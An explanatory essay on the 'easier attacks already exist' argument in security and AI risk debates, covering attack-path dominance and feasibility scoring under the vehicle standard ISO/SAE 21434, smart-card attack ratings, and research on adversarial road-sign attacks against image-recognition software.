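# The "easier attacks already exist" argument in security and AI risk debates

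## What the argument says and what it is used to conclude

When a researcher reports a new way to attack a car, a power grid or a computer network, people often reply that attackers already have easier ways to do the same harm. This argument is old in computer security and counterterrorism, and it now comes up constantly in debates about how much artificial intelligence (AI) helps criminals and terrorists. It is often right, but people also use it to settle questions that it cannot settle alone, such as whether a company should release a new AI model.

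In the simplest case, an attacker can put a carefully designed pattern of marks on a stop sign to make image-recognition software misread it. Papers on the subject often warn that self-driving cars could crash as a result. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) answers that an attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it over. Neither method takes any knowledge of machine learning, and signs already fall over in the wind. Whether these methods serve the same goal as the pattern is a separate dispute. The paper makes the same argument about forged checks. An attacker could in theory design a check so that a bank's software reads a larger sum than the one written on it, but forgers already cheat banks without fooling any software.

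Spelled out, the reasoning has four premises:

1. The attacker wants a certain result.
2. An existing method already produces that result.
3. The existing method costs the attacker less than the new one.
4. Attackers choose the method that costs them less.

Premise 1 is part of what security engineers call a threat model, a statement of who might attack a system, what they want, what they can do and what limits them. Without one, "easier" has no meaning, because it depends on who is attacking and what they are trying to do.

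The "method" in the other premises is an attack path, a sequence of steps from the attacker's starting position to a harmful result. In *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, a guide to assessing security risks in car electronics, Breier and Hou (2026) insist on writing out the whole path and counting everything it requires. This matters because the clever step is rarely the only one. Someone who has worked out how to fool a car's camera still has to reach the right sign unnoticed, as does someone who plans to cover the sign with a bag.

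Cost here is only partly money. Engineers speak of attack potential, meaning the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment that a path demands. Two paths can differ in opposite directions, one needing an expert for a day and the other an amateur for a month, and then premise 3 has no plain answer until somebody says which of these the attacker is short of. (There is a formal test, dominance, for the cases where the answer is plain.)

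Premise 4 resembles a textbook rule, the *Principle of Easiest Penetration*, which a lecture slide from California State University, Northridge, presents as a warning to expect an intruder to use any available means. The principle is weaker than premise 4 because it doesn't predict which route the intruder will take. It is a warning against assuming that the attack will come by the most obvious route, or by the best-defended one. Joshua Saxe comes much closer to premise 4 in his essay *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, where he writes that attackers pursue the outcomes they want "in the easiest ways possible", given their own social and economic circumstances.

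### Four conclusions

People who accept the premises go on to draw at least four different conclusions from them, often without noticing which one they have drawn.

- Prediction: attackers will not use the new method.
- Risk: the new method adds no risk.
- Priority: defenders should fix the easier attack first.
- Permission: a company may deploy the technology, or a researcher may publish it.

The prediction follows most directly, though only for the attackers whom the threat model describes. Saxe's essay is mainly an argument for it. He points out that attackers have been slow to adopt even AI capabilities that are free and need no special skill. He also doubts that AI that finds software flaws will cause a sudden, large rise in attacks, because using a new flaw against a real target takes far more skill than running an AI-assisted phishing business. His forecast is about today's criminals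 and has little bearing on people who have never attacked anything because they lacked the skill.

A hypothetical example shows how much the other conclusions differ. A company has two weaknesses that give access to the same confidential records. An outsider with no special skill could exploit the easy one in a day, while the hard one would take an expert three months. The company can afford to fix only one this year, and all four premises are true of the thief it has in mind.

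A defender who can pay to secure only one route should secure the easier one. If the defender secured the harder route instead, thieves would keep using the easy one and the money would be wasted. The argument is sound up to this point.

But the hard path may still add risk. Once the company has closed the easy path, the hard one is the easiest way in. Breier and Hou give the same order of work for car electronics. Where an open service port exposes a secret key, the manufacturer closes the port first and then reassesses the laboratory attack on that key, which may then be the easiest attack left. The hard path may add risk even before the easy one is closed. Suppose the expert spends the three months finding a flaw in software that two hundred companies share. A thief who wants one company's records will still prefer the one-day job, but stealing from all two hundred would take two hundred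 days by the easy path and only a little more than three months by the hard one. Breier and Hou accept the claim that a physical attack "adds nothing" only where the consequences are the same and the defender either cannot remove the easier path or has decided to tolerate it.

Suppose someone asks to publish a tool that automates the hard path. The existence of the easy path does not settle whether they should, because the three-month figure describes the situation before publication. Breier and Hou's ratings show how much publication can change. They add up points for the five kinds of resource an attack requires. A total of 13 or less means the attack is highly feasible, and 25 or more means its feasibility is very low. One laboratory attack on the check that a car's computer runs at start-up scores 27 for the first person to develop it, but 11 for a follower who has the published procedure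 and the same unlimited access to the hardware. Anyone who cites premise 3 in favor of publishing therefore has to compare how difficult the two paths will be after publication.

Whether to permit a technology also depends on its benefits, which the premises don't cover. Saxe's *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* does consider them in opposing restrictions on Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find software flaws. Saxe argues that earlier tools, such as the testing kit Metasploit, also served both attackers and defenders, and that the benefit to defenders rightly decided the debate in each case. That benefit is a reason to permit a technology even if it adds some risk. Evidence could overturn that reason, and Saxe accepts that locking down a frontier model may someday make sense.

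### Why security people value the argument

Defenders never have enough money to fix everything, so an argument that lets them set some attacks aside is very useful to them. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, made this argument a formal step. They reviewed well-known attacks on machine-learning systems and listed reasons to discount them. The first reason was that the attacker would have to pass up an easier way to reach the same goal. For instance, someone who wants to give a patient a false cancer diagnosis could alter the scan so that the software misreads it, but changing the medical record is much less work.

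Their arithmetic shows what hangs on this. A "robust" model, one that is hard to fool, usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Let *A* be the accuracy of the normal model, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If every error costs the same, and training costs nothing extra, the two models break even when

*z* = *pA*.

If a normal model is 95% accurate and *p*, the share of inputs that are attacks, is 1%, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, a loss of no more than 0.95 of a percentage point. According to the easier-attacks argument, *p* is close to zero when attackers have easier methods available, so almost any loss of accuracy outweighs the benefit of robustness. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not pay for robust models.

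The result is sensible for most companies, but it depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs. If a successful attack costs a hundred times as much as an ordinary mistake and *p* is still 1%, then by the same equation the robust model can give up about 48 percentage points before it becomes the worse choice. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the two costs can differ by orders of magnitude, and that robust models may then be worth having.

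The argument's other attraction is that it counters the pull of dramatic scenarios. The security writer Bruce Schneier has complained for two decades about "movie-plot threats", which his essay *Beyond Security Theater* (2009) defines as overly specific attack scenarios. One of his standard examples is terrorists with crop dusters. In *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots* (2005), he observed that such stories frighten people more than data do, and that officials respond by defending against the last plot or the most vivid one. If a government spends billions protecting subways and the terrorists bomb a bus, it has wasted the money. After attackers killed people with guns and grenades in Mumbai in 2008, he noted in *Lessons from Mumbai* that "Low-tech is very effective."

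When an article called for round-the-clock police at a university football stadium, Schneier estimated that the United States had about 200,000 comparable places, and that guarding them all would take a million officers and $100 billion a year.

Schneier's complaint, however, differs slightly from the easier-attacks argument and in one respect counts against it. In *Movie-Plot Threats in the Guardian*, he says that a terrorist loses nothing by switching targets. If that is so, and there are hundreds of thousands of easy targets, then fixing the easiest one first achieves very little, because the next is just as easy. He instead recommends spending on intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which help whatever the plot is. The conclusion that defenders should fix the easiest attacks first requires a short list of easy attacks that they can block.

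People can object to movie-plot scenarios and still take the risks of new technology seriously. Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, expects AI that finds software flaws to bring "a more dangerous short-term future" because many systems never receive the repairs. This expectation does not depend on any single scenario coming true.

### The opposite error

People easily move from saying that attackers have easier methods to saying that no attacker has ever used the harder one, and the two claims often appear together. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) discusses a family of mathematically sophisticated methods for evading software that watches network traffic for intruders. The paper cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of a real attacker using these methods, adds that simpler ones are more practical,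 and concludes that most defenses against the sophisticated methods impose a large burden for little benefit.

The point about simpler methods rests on a comparison of costs, while the point about evidence rests on how often a method has been used in the past. A method may have no recorded uses because attackers prefer something easier, which would support premise 4. But it may also have been too expensive until recently, or victims may have failed to notice it. In those cases, the lack of recorded uses is a poor basis for predicting whether attackers will use the method next year.

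Software companies learned in the 1990s that attackers could exploit flaws the companies had dismissed as theoretical. The hacker group L0pht's website attributed the line "That vulnerability is completely theoretical" to Microsoft and followed it with the group's slogan, "Making the theoretical practical since 1992". Jericho (2017), in *that vulnerability is theoretical*, traced the exchange to an archived copy of the page. Companies had a financial reason to ignore such flaws. Dan Wallach, a computer scientist at Rice University, said in a 2015 Washington Post article, reprinted by the Daily Herald, that people spend money on real problems and not on hypothetical ones. A limited budget is a good reason to ignore attacks that belong in a movie plot, but companies can just as easily use it as an excuse to ignore a flaw until somebody exploits it.

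The most serious example is the attack of September 11, 2001. Before it, al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans, according to *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report (2004). Months earlier, a former head of analysis at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had warned against organizing counterterrorism around "catastrophic" attacks, because most of the terrorism the country was likely to face would be less severe. He may well have been right about most attacks. Military planners had also dropped an exercise scenario in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, partly because it distracted from the exercise's main subject and partly because they found it too unrealistic.

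The Commission quotes a judgment that is almost word for word the easier-attacks argument. In August 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration thought a suicide hijacking unlikely, "an option of last resort", because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. This reasoning was sound for hijackers who wanted prisoners freed, but the analysts had premise 1 wrong.

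Schneier blames the attack on poor coordination and poor local control within the FBI, along with some luck for the attackers, rather than on a failure of imagination. He thinks that more imagination only produces more movie plots. The 9/11 Commission did count imagination among the failures, but its evidence partly supports him. Officials had imagined the attack, and there were at least tens of thousands of warnings about al Qaeda and other terrorists. The Commission found that officials had not done the routine work of picking out the most dangerous possibilities, deciding what early signs each would give, and looking for those signs. That work costs much less than guarding every target, and it seems the better answer to a threat that is grave, unproven and more expensive for the attacker than the alternatives.

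### Where the argument comes up

The debate over road signs is about whether a doctored sign does the same harm as a fallen one. For vehicle-to-vehicle radio, which cars use to share their position and speed, the debate is about how many victims one prepared attack can reach. Arguments about the power grid compare physical sabotage with computer intrusion by how far away the attacker can be and how likely the attacker is to get caught. The debate over AI-made fakes is about marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what exists without it, since people could doctor photographs long before AI. In hacking, *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes generative AI as adding speed and volume to operations that attackers were already running, which leaves open whether it also brings in new attackers. Much of the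 information about biological weapons is already public, and the disagreement there is about whether an AI model gives people skill that documents alone do not.

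## Dominance: when one attack makes another irrelevant

These debates all depend on comparing two attacks, which people usually do by feel. Breier and Hou give the strictest published version of this comparison, developed for a practical problem. Carmakers cannot afford laboratory tests of every computer in a car against every physical attack. They also cannot ignore physical attacks, because researchers have carried them out on real car parts and a United Nations regulation calls for manufacturers to consider them. Engineers therefore need a rule for which attacks they can safely leave out.

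The rule compares two attack paths, *P* and *P′*. Let *C*(*P*) be the set of harms that *P* can cause. Let **v**(*P*) be a list of five levels, one for each thing that the complete path demands: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity (how hard it is to get the necessary access) and equipment. Then *P′* dominates *P* if

*C*(*P′*) ⊇ *C*(*P*) and **v**(*P′*) ≤ **v**(*P*) in every component.

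In words, *P′* can cause every harm that *P* can and requires no more than *P* on any of the five factors. *P′* does not dominate *P* if *P* can cause even one harm that *P′* cannot, or if *P′* requires more on even one factor.

Suppose a company has two weaknesses, one that an unskilled outsider can exploit in a day and one that takes an expert three months. If a thief wants only that company's records, the one-day attack dominates, provided it also needs no more knowledge, access or equipment. Neither attack dominates if two hundred companies share the second weakness and the thief wants all their records. The three-month attack still takes more time and skill, but the one-day attack works on only one company, so it can't cause all the harm that the three-month attack can.

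Security researchers already had a simpler version of this idea. *Attack trees* are diagrams of the ways to reach a harmful result, and *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) compares the attacks in them by cost and damage. An attack that costs 1 unit and does 200 units of damage dominates one that costs 4 and does the same damage. It does not dominate an attack that costs 5 and does 310, since some attackers will accept a higher cost to do more harm. With a single number for cost, any two attacks that do equal damage can be compared. Breier and Hou split cost into five factors, so in many pairs of attack paths neither dominates the other, and an analyst who claims dominance has to show much more.

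### Why a dominated path drops out

Breier and Hou built their test for users of ISO/SAE 21434, the main international standard for security engineering in road vehicles. Under the standard, engineers list the harms that could follow from an attack, the threats that could lead to those harms, and the attack paths that could carry out each threat. They rate each path's feasibility as high, medium, low or very low. To rate a threat *t* as a whole, they can use a rule that the standard offers as an example, which is to take the rating of its most feasible path:

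φ(*t*) = max φ(*P*), over all paths *P* that carry out *t*.

Suppose *P′* dominates *P*. Any sensible rating φ stays the same or falls when a path demands more, so φ(*P′*) is at least as high as φ(*P*). *P* can therefore at most tie for the maximum, and deleting it from the list leaves the threat's rating unchanged. This lets the engineers skip an expensive laboratory test of *P*. They also don't need to agree on how many points an expert is worth compared with a month of work, because the proof uses only the order of the levels.

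The result does not show that *P* adds no risk. The rating is a maximum over paths, so a threat with ten equally easy paths gets the same rating as a threat with one, even though an attacker who fails at the first path could try the others. The rating also measures how much a path requires of an attacker, and whether attackers choose the path that requires the least is a separate, empirical question.

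The result also lasts only as long as *P′* exists. Once defenders close *P′*, *P* may be the highest of the remaining paths. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) works through a textbook case of money theft. With no defenses, the cheapest attack costs the thief 90 units and goes through a cash machine. If the bank spends 30 units on covering the keypad, the cheapest attack costs 150 and goes through online banking. If the bank spends another 20 on text-message checks, the cheapest attack is to return to the cash machine and defeat the keypad cover, for a total of 165. An analyst who had ruled out online banking at the start would have missed the second defense.

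### Remediable and inherent dominance

Because dominance depends on the easier path staying open, Breier and Hou distinguish two cases. Dominance is *remediable* if a security control within the product's scope can remove *P′* or make it demanding enough that it no longer dominates *P*. Otherwise, it is *inherent*.

The paper's example of remediable dominance is an open service port on a car's gateway computer. The port exposes a secret that is the same in every car of that type, and it dominates two laboratory attacks that could also extract the secret. After the engineers lock the port, they still have no evidence that the computer would resist either laboratory attack. Without that evidence, the method rates both attacks as highly feasible, with a risk value of 4 out of 5. Testing the computer's resistance would take two separate evaluations. The engineers instead redesign the system so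 that the computer no longer holds a shared secret, which removes the threat. If they had treated the laboratory attacks as permanently irrelevant, they would have locked the port and left the secret in the computer.

Inherent dominance is different because the defender cannot fix the easier attack first. Some laboratory attacks only force one of a car's computers to restart. An attacker close enough to do that can also block the wiring the computer uses to communicate, which causes the same loss of service. That weakness is in the communication protocol, so no control in the computer itself would remove it. The laboratory attack gives the attacker nothing extra, and the example meets Breier and Hou's condition for the easier-attacks argument: "it holds only if the consequences are the same."

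Whether the easier attack can be fixed depends on who is defending. The supplier of a single computer cannot change the protocol that allows it, but the engineers who write the protocol's next version may be able to remove the attack.

Breier and Hou also treat dominance as inherent when the manufacturer could close the easier path but has decided to accept its risk. In their example, anyone who can reach an interior light's control unit can also reach its wiring and send it commands, and the manufacturer accepts this because the harm is moderate. Attacking the unit's hardware then gives the attacker nothing more. "Inherent" is an odd word for a choice the manufacturer could reverse, but the method partly compensates by requiring a written record of the assumptions. For the light, the recorded assumptions are that the unit holds no secret shared with other units and controls only lighting.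 Engineers reopen the question if the design or the list of likely attackers changes, if the car gains a new secret or security check that needs protecting, or if someone publishes an attack on the same family of components.

Some evidence supports checking the simple paths first. Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on car components. In seven, the attacker got in through a mechanism for servicing, starting or updating the component, and only four included an attack on the encryption itself. But just one of the ten studies directly showed both an easier and a harder path to the same secret. Breier and Hou also chose the ten cases by hand, and all of them were successes, so the counts don't show how common dominance is in practice.

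### Five factors and a total

To compare paths, engineers need levels for each factor. ISO/SAE 21434 does not prescribe any, but an annex offers an example scale for attack potential, on which more demanding attacks score more points. The scale is adapted from a method for certifying the security of computer products.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day (0), 1 week (1), 1 month (4), 6 months (17), longer (19) |
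| Expertise | layman (0), proficient (3), expert (6), multiple experts (8) |
| Knowledge of the target | public (0), restricted (3), confidential (7), strictly confidential (11) |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited (0), easy (1), moderate (4), difficult (10) |
| Equipment | standard (0), specialized (4), bespoke (7), multiple bespoke (9) |

The engineers add up the five scores. A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

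These are only example values, but they matter a good deal in practice. ISO (2021) describes the standard as not legally mandatory but increasingly a de facto requirement. The values may also remain in use for some time, since Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, expected work on the next edition to start in 2026 and take at least three years.

The table compares two invented paths, A and B, that lead to exactly the same harm. Its last column shows path A again with one factor changed.

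| Factor | Path A | Path B | Path A, changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 week (1) | up to 1 month (4) | up to 1 week (1) |
| Expertise | proficient (3) | expert (6) | proficient (3) |
| Knowledge | public (0) | restricted (3) | confidential (7) |
| Window of opportunity | easy (1) | moderate (4) | easy (1) |
| Equipment | standard (0) | specialized (4) | standard (0) |
| Total | 5 | 21 | 12 |
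| Feasibility | high | low | high |

In its original form, A requires less than B on all five factors, so A dominates B. Anyone who can carry out B can also carry out A, so B does not change the threat's rating as long as A remains possible.

Now suppose that A requires confidential knowledge of the product. Neither path dominates any more, since A is easier on four factors and B on the fifth. But A's total rises from 5 to 12, which still counts as high feasibility, and B's stays at 21, so an analyst who compares only the totals will still conclude that B is irrelevant. That may be true for an employee who has the right documents, but an outsider who cannot get them has to use B.

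The maximum rule doesn't reveal this either, because A still has the higher rating, but that ranking now depends on the points in the table. If an organization gave confidential knowledge 20 points instead of 7, A's total would be 25, its feasibility would be very low, and B would set the rating for the threat. When A dominated B, no choice of points could have had that effect, as long as harder levels never scored less than easier ones.

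On the same scale, an expert's day counts as slightly harder to obtain than an amateur's month. If the other factors are equal, the expert's day scores 6 and the amateur's month scores 4, so the amateur's path is rated easier. If the amateur needs five weeks instead of four, the amateur's score jumps to 17 and the expert's path is rated much easier. Few people would say that an extra week changes the threat that much. Breier and Hou cite an earlier study of machine-learning models in automated driving, in which Schröder and Breier concluded that a single value cannot express an attacker's effort.

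### The first attacker and the follower

The effort an attack requires can drop suddenly once the attack is published. The laboratory attack on a car's start-up check scores 27 for the first attacker and 11 for a follower. Developing it takes up to six months (17 points), an expert (6) and specialized equipment (4). The other two factors score zero, because the attack needs only public knowledge and an attacker who owns the car or has bought a spare unit has unlimited access. After publication, a follower still needs the expertise and equipment but can finish within a week (1 point), so the entire 16-point difference comes from the time the first attacker spent on discovery.

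The follower's total of 11 points, a high rating, is based on the same unlimited access. For a follower in a repair workshop, who has the car for hours or days, the total is 15, or medium. For someone who would have to remove a part from a stranger's car and put it back unnoticed, it is 21, or low. So the same attack on the same computer can receive any of the four ratings.

Publication does not always make this much difference. Breier and Hou scored three other hardware steps the same way. The scores for two fall from 14 to 8, partly because the follower needs less skill. The score for the third, reading data out through an open port, falls only from 4 to 3 because there was little to discover.

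Publication can reverse dominance. Suppose an older attack causes the same harm as the one on the start-up check and needs the same skill, knowledge, access and equipment, but takes up to a month each time, for a score of 14. Before publication, the older attack dominates the new one, and an analyst can correctly say that attackers have an easier way. The day after publication, the new attack takes a week at most and dominates the older one, so the analyst's assessment is now wrong even though the car hasn't changed.

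Breier and Hou therefore tell engineers to rate a known attack by what an attacker needs to repeat it, unless evidence shows that the discovery work must be redone for each new unit. Cars can stay on the road for well over a decade, so methods and stolen secrets have plenty of time to spread. The evaluation manual of the Common Criteria (2022), an international system for certifying the security of computer products, similarly warns that readily available information may "substantially enhance the attack potential of a given attacker".

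Smart-card evaluators use this distinction in their scoring. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, requires them to rate an attack in two phases. The first, identification, covers the effort of creating the attack and showing that it works, and ends with a script that describes every step. The second, exploitation, covers the effort of a different attacker who follows the script on another card. Evaluators score each phase separately, then add the scores.

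An invented example shows how the second phase, exploitation, can change a card's rating even when the work of discovery is the same. Suppose an expert needs more than a month and specialized equipment to discover an attack on a card, with everything else at its easiest level. Identification scores 13 points. If a merely proficient attacker with the same kind of equipment can repeat the attack in less than a day, exploitation adds 9, for a total of 22. If every repetition takes an expert more than a month, exploitation adds 16, for a total of 29. In the bands reproduced by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, a card scoring 22 resists attackers of "Enhanced-Basic" potential, and a card scoring 29 resists attackers of "Moderate" potential.

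If the discovery exposes a master key shared by all the cards, exploitation generally earns no points under ENISA's rules, because the script already contains the key. The total then stays at 13, which is too low for any rating.

The smart-card rules assume that the first attacker shares everything with the others. A footnote calls this the worst case and notes that it is not always correct, particularly when criminals attack for profit and would have to share with their rivals. This is a fair objection to rating every attack as if a follower were carrying it out, because a gang has good reason to keep a profitable method secret. A researcher who publishes a method, however, gives it to everybody. The two scores are more useful for judging the easier-attacks argument if they are kept separate. Someone deciding whether to publish an attack needs to know both who could invent it, which the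 identification score helps to show, and who could use it afterwards, which the exploitation score shows.

### Disputes over the scale

Engineers who use the car standard have complained about the ratings since soon after it appeared. In *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment*, Greiner, Massierer and colleagues (2022) described their first months of applying it at a company that supplies carmakers. They found that the standard failed to ensure, among other things, that feasibility ratings were realistic and consistent. According to Breier and Hou's summary, they singled out the window of opportunity, a factor that analysts interpret very differently from one another.

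This factor can decide a rating by itself, because it is worth up to 10 points and the band for low feasibility is only five points wide. Two analysts who agree on every technical point can still reach different ratings if one imagines the car's owner, who has unlimited access, and the other imagines a thief with ten minutes in a parking garage. Breier and Hou propose naming the possible attackers in advance and basing the rating on the one with the widest access among those who could cause the harm.

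In *WOLVES*, Kamtam, Lu and colleagues (2025) object that feasibility ratings normally rest on this kind of subjective expert judgment, and instead estimate the window of opportunity by simulating traffic. Their case study has one attacker and one target, connected by Bluetooth, across different British motorways. This may work for wireless attacks on moving cars, but it is less clear how a traffic simulation would show how long a mechanic is alone with a customer's car.

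A test for dominance avoids some of this trouble. If two paths need the same access, analysts can agree on which path dominates even if they disagree about how hard that access is to get. That disagreement matters again when the paths need different kinds of access, and changing how points are assigned won't settle it.

Companies that don't use the five factors face a more basic problem. Breier and Hou show that the standard's two other example approaches, which *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) also describes, rate every physical attack as very low. In one of them, the rating is based only on where the attacker is. Attacks over a network rate high, attacks from an adjacent network medium, attacks that need local access low, and attacks that need physical access very low, regardless of the target or how weak its protection is.

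The other approach uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used method for scoring software flaws. It multiplies four numbers, for the attacker's position (*V*), the complexity of the attack (*C*), the privileges it requires (*P*) and whether a user has to take part (*U*):

*E* = 8.22 · *V* · *C* · *P* · *U*.

Any result of 1.05 or less counts as very low feasibility. For a physical attack, *V* is 0.20 and the product of the other three numbers is at most 0.556, so *E* is at most 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.556, or about 0.91. Even the easiest physical attack is therefore rated as having very low feasibility.

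Analysts who use either approach will conclude that physical attacks hardly matter without having compared two paths or checked that the consequences are the same. In Breier and Hou's example design, all seven physical paths receive a risk value of 1 or 2 out of 5. In their experience, companies commonly act only on values of 3 or more. Such a company would not have acted on any of the seven, including the open port that exposed the secret shared by every car of that type.

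## The attacker's goal: altered road signs and knocked-over ones

Knocking over a stop sign takes less skill than designing a pattern that makes a computer misread it. Whether an attacker would always do better to knock the sign over therefore depends mostly on whether doing so can cause all the same harms.

The pattern is an adversarial example, an input that an attacker designs to make a machine-learning model err. Interest in these examples grew rapidly around 2014, when researchers found that tiny changes to a picture could make good image-recognition software give a wildly wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a well-known case in which the software correctly labels a photograph of a panda, then labels an almost identical copy a gibbon. Road signs are harder to attack than digital photographs because a moving camera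 records them from changing distances and angles, and in changing light.

### The experiments of 2017 and 2018

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and their software classified it as a different sign that they had chosen in advance. This happened in 100% of the images taken in the laboratory and 84.8% of the video frames recorded from a moving car. The stickers were easy to see, but they resembled graffiti, which most people ignore.

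Eykholt and colleagues built the sign-reading models themselves and assumed an attacker who knew everything about them. The experiment used a car only to carry the camera and did not attack the car's own software.

Skeptics replied within months. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran the same pictures and videos through two widely used detectors, which found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Eykholt's models were classifiers, which label a picture already cropped to the sign. A car needs a detector, which must first find the sign in a whole street scene. The detector frames the sign slightly differently each time, and Lu and colleagues suspected that this disrupts the pattern. An earlier paper, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), reported a drive-by test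 in which the software also rarely misread altered stop signs.

Lu's title was right to include the word "currently", because Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their method to one of the two detectors, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first success against the sign recognition in a commercial car. So the objection that the attack doesn't work lasted less than two years. People have kept making the other objection, that attackers have something easier, for much longer because it applies even to an attack that works perfectly.

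### A sign on the ground

Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that knocking a sign over is easier than altering it. A subtle pattern takes a lot of effort and expertise, they wrote, and may still fail on a real car whose software the attacker has never examined. A fallen sign is out of the camera's view in any light and from any angle. Serban, Poll and Visser agreed in *Adversarial Examples* (2018) that covering or removing the sign is easier.

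Gilmer and colleagues added that self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. Signs fall in the wind, some intersections lack a sign they should have, and detectors miss some normal signs. Carmakers therefore need cars that stay safe when they fail to detect a stop sign, whatever the reason.

This second point seems to undercut the first, but it applies to both attacks. If cars can cope with a missing sign, they won't crash when someone knocks the sign over or when a pattern hides it from the software. If they can't cope, both attacks work, and knocking the sign over doesn't require a computer. Either way, the pattern adds nothing for an attacker who only wants cars to miss the sign, and a carmaker who solves the missing-sign problem has dealt with both attacks.

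*AdROD* (2026), a study of defenses, tested a simulated car with an altered stop sign. The car starts to brake only after detecting the sign in at least three video frames, and otherwise it drives on. A sign knocked over and lying in the grass would cause the same missed stop.

Gilmer and colleagues' criticism extended beyond road signs to well over fifty papers that had proposed or tested defenses on the assumption that an attacker may change an input only very slightly. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need a change that no person could detect, and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream a boxing match have to get it past copyright software, but their viewers will tolerate odd cropping. Spammers write their messages from scratch, so they have no original to resemble. Someone on a building's banned list needs a disguise that the guards don't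 find strange, which is a much looser requirement than looking unchanged.

They conceded that subtlety often helps, because it can let an attacker deny having done anything or keep using an attack for longer before anyone detects it. But they considered it an advantage, not a requirement, which matters for one of the replies below.

### A missing sign is not a misread sign

Altering a sign can give the car false information, while knocking it over only removes it. *DARTS* (2018) considered only attacks that aim at a particular misreading, on the grounds that they are more realistic. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes three dangerous kinds of attack, which make the car brake, speed up, or ignore a stop sign that it misreads as a speed limit. Only the last is much like removing the sign, and it was the hardest to produce.

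Researchers have also designed patterns that the software mistakes for road signs. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that a car on a highway could detect a 5 km/h limit and brake suddenly with traffic behind it. An attacker can't cause this sudden braking by knocking over a stop sign.

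This reply rules out the knocked-over sign as an example, but the critic can still make the argument by naming an easier way to cause the same misreading, and for most misreadings there is one. Someone who wants cars to detect a false speed limit, for example, could use an ordinary counterfeit sign, which also requires no machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues mention a version of this, covering a sign with a picture of a different one. The counterfeit differs from the pattern in that human drivers can read it too.

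### Tests on production cars

For years, researchers tested these attacks almost entirely on academic software. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reproduced three published methods for hiding signs and tried them on four recent car models from leading brands. It tested 30 combinations of car, sign and method, three times each, at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a parking structure.

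Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of the methods on unfamiliar software. The other two combinations worked every time, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. That car's system was more vulnerable than the academic models, so the low average is a poor guide to how vulnerable any particular car is.

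Wang and colleagues traced part of the gap to memory. Three of the four cars stored each sign they detected until they had driven past its position, even if the sign had been out of sight for a minute. An attacker trying to hide a sign from such a car therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, while an attacker faking a sign only has to succeed once.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the car has *n* separate chances to detect a sign, and that a pattern works on each chance with probability *q*, independently of the others. Then

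probability of hiding a real sign = *q*ⁿ

probability of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

A hiding pattern that works 90% of the time has only about a 35% chance of working in all ten of ten tries, while a faking pattern that works just 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of working at least once. These figures assume the tries are independent. Real video frames resemble their neighbors, so the true effect is smaller, but more tries still favor faking.

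Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The one car without it resisted all six attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on it, and the two successful attacks both fooled the same car, which had memory.

Ma and colleagues tested the other kind of attack, the fake sign, on two production cars. They drove each car past the pattern ten times per scenario, with the pattern either straight ahead or off to the side. A 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of the runs. They did not measure whether the cars braked. In a separate simulation, their fake stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while three versions of earlier attacks never did.

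These results make faking a sign the case more worth debating. Hiding a stop sign is the most famous example, but patterns have done worst at this goal on real cars, and knocking the sign over achieves the same result. Faking a sign has worked much better, at least on the two cars that Ma and colleagues tried, and knocking over a sign can't achieve that. Critics who use the stop-sign example are right about it, but their argument addresses only the weaker attack.

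### What people notice

The remaining difference between a pattern and a counterfeit sign is what people see. Drivers and police can read the counterfeit and may realize that something is wrong. If an attacker needs the software to detect a sign that people don't see, neither a counterfeit nor a knocked-over sign will work, so the argument that easier attacks already exist fails in that case.

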